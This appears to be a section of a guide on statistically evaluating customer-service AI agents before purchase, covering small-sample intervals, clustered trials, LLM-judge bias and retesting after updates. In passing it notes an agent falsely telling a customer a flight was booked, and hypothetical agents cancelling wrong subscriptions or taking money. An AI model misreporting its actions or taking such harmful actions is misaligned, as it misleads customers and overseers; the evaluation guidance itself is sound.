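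A short pilot can rule an agent out, but it can't show that the agent is good enough. If the company will accept a failure rate of 5% at most, three failures in the first ten trials are enough to reject the agent, because an agent that met the standard would fail that often only about 1% of the time.

Miller recommends the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of trials. After ten successes in ten trials, this gives a margin of zero, as if the agent were certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the objection is decisive for a buyer with 40 requests. In its simulations of small tests, only Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals, which use a slightly longer formula, contained the true value as often as their stated confidence level implied.

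### Why 600 trials are not 600 observations

Suppose the agent misunderstands annual contracts and one of the 40 requests is about such a contract. The agent may fail all 15 trials of that request, but those failures reveal only one fault. Another random set of 40 might have included three requests about annual contracts, or none.

Statisticians measure this problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for tests of language models:

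design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of trials per request, and ρ measures how alike the results for the same request are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different requests, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 15 trials per request and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 8, so 600 trials are as informative as 75 independent ones. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 15, and the 600 trials are as informative as 40 independent ones.

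Ignoring such groups can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating all the questions as independent.

The company could also spend its 600 trials differently. In one of Miller's examples, questions are spread evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. The average would then have these standard errors:

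| Requests | Trials per request | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.6 points |
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 points |

Testing 600 different requests once each would give the best estimate of the average, but it can't show whether rewording or rerunning a request changes the result. Writing 600 requests also takes far longer than writing 40.

The right choice depends on what the company wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Fifteen trials per request measure accuracy on the test questions well. But customers will bring new requests, so the company needs to know accuracy on the wider range, which is always less certain.

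Software can account for the grouping, as in the program described in *evalci* (2026), which repeatedly draws whole groups of results at random to see how much the average varies. But 40 requests are rather few for such methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against this kind of resampling for tests with fewer than 100 items, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for another common method. A simpler approach is to give each request a single result, such as whether all 15 trials succeeded, and calculate a Wilson interval from the 40 results.

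### Grading the conversations

Testers should check the account as well as the reply. Anthropic points out that an agent may tell a customer it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. For the double payment, a program can check that the agent issued exactly one refund of the right amount to the right person.

Even simple checks can be wrong. A grader for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Testers should read some of the failed conversations before they blame the agent.

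A program can't easily judge whether an explanation is clear and correct, so testers often use a language model instead. They may check that the model usually agrees with people and then trust the rest of its marks. Arawjo found that this is unsafe because, for many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

Suppose two agents are equally good, but one writes longer replies. The grader favours length, so it wrongly passes 5% of that agent's conversations, but it marks all the others correctly. The grader then agrees with people on 97.5% of all conversations, yet gives the wordier agent a false lead of 5 points.

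Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human marks to estimate and remove the grader's bias. In its simplest form,

corrected score = grader's score on everything + (people's score − grader's score on the sample people marked)

Suppose the grader passes 92% of the 600 conversations, but on a random sample it passes 93% and people pass only 88%. The corrected score is then five points lower, at 87%. The correction is an estimate, so it needs a reasonable number of human marks for each agent. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15, and the company should mark more than that, spread over many different requests.

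### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose that the company tests two agents on the 600 wording trials and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Success on original wording | 90% | 90% |
| Success on paraphrases | 90% | 90% |
| Requests right in all 15 trials | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Flips from right to wrong | 0 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
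| Flips from wrong to right | 0 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
| Errors corrected after the customer objected | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Trials with a severe failure | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 |

The testers ran each wording three times and counted a flip when the majority result for a paraphrase differed from that for the original. A failure was severe if the agent cancelled the wrong subscription or took money it shouldn't have.

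Agent A failed every trial of four requests, all about annual contracts, by telling the customer it couldn't help. Agent B's failures were spread across 30 requests. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of requests that succeed in every trial is 77% to 96% for A and 14% to 40% for B, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The company should first check that the four requests A failed are fair. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If the requests are sound, the company could have its staff handle annual contracts and consider A for the rest. Because it noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, it needs to test that arrangement on new requests. Even if A succeeded on 36 out of 36 requests, it could still fail up to 8% of other requests at least some of the time.

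Agent B recovers from errors better, probably because it can do the tasks and only sometimes gets them wrong. But a customer can object only to a mistake she notices. Twelve errors are also too few to measure the recovery rate precisely, so testers should send a follow-up after every wrong answer, including wrong answers to paraphrased questions. B could still be useful for preparing replies and refunds for an employee to approve.

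A single score for severity could hide some of this. Princeton University gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity, and multiplies the average weight of the violations by how often they occur. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of its tasks gets a risk of 0.05, and so does one with high-severity violations in 5%, though most companies would much rather have the first. Princeton also reports frequency and severity separately, and a buyer should also list every severe failure.

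### Setting the passing marks

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the agent scored is good enough. The right threshold depends on the use. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), based on a project that paired 17 companies using AI with 16 testing firms, notes that less error is acceptable in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot.

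It also matters whether a person checks the agent's work, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports test results should state which kind of use they have in mind. Suppose that an employee takes five minutes to handle a request and one minute to check the agent's proposal. With a success rate of p, the average time per request is

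1 + 5(1 − p) minutes

At a 90% success rate, this is a minute and a half. The agent saves time at any rate above 20%, provided the employee notices the mistakes.

Employees will miss some failures, though. If they catch nine out of ten of Agent B's severe failures, the rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, so at 1,000 requests a day, about two customers a day would still lose a subscription or money. The company can compare that with its staff's own error rate, as IMDA suggests. IMDA also warns that reviewers get tired and trust the system too readily when there is a lot to check, so a catch rate measured during a quiet period may not last.

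An agent that acts alone needs a stricter standard. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard-gates", which are tests where a single failure is unacceptable. Its example is Litmus, a Singapore government testing service with an adjustable default threshold of 95% safe responses. Even one failure on a high-stakes case should be investigated and fixed, whatever the overall score.

The company could require no severe failures in its test, which would exclude Agent B. Agent A would pass, but that wouldn't show that its severe failures are rare enough. If all 600 trials were independent, its rate could still be as high as 0.5%. If severe failures depend on the kind of request, the 40 requests show only that at most about 7% of requests lead to them. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different requests without a severe failure.

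Few buyers will run a test that large. Limiting what the agent can do is more practical. For example, the company can require an employee to approve refunds above €50 and make every cancellation reversible for a week. It can then relax these limits as it gathers evidence from real use.

### Retesting after an update

A vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or appearance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that even an unchanged model can perform differently when a provider changes how it runs the model. The company should record the version it tested and ask the vendor for notice of changes. IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after any significant change to the model, its instructions or the systems it connects to, and running a smaller set of tests at regular intervals.

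The company should test the new version on the same requests as the old one, so that it can compare the results request by request. Suppose that five requests that used to succeed in every trial no longer do, and one has improved. If updates were equally likely to help or harm each of the six, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the company should investigate before it concludes that the agent got worse. All six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so six losses would be stronger evidence of a decline. The company should also investigate any new severe failure, whatever the totals.

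Reusing the same requests risks fitting the agent to the test. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be able to read the requests as soon as the company runs them. The company may also adjust the agent's instructions until the 40 requests succeed. The engineer in *Building an internal agent* got one set of customer-service tests to pass almost always "by tuning them closely". Such tests are useful for catching faults that return, but passing them is little evidence that the agent will handle new requests.

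The Network therefore recommends using separate examples for tuning and for the final test. It suggests starting with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more. With only 40 requests, the company would have 8 to 12 for the final test, which is too few. It would do better to keep all 40 for the final test and collect another 20 for tuning. NIST has launched a programme that likewise tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

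After a major update, the company should run the old requests to look for lost abilities and a fresh random set to estimate the current failure rate. Employees can also read a random sample of customer conversations each week to find failures that nobody thought to test, then add the requests that caused them to the tests for the next update.
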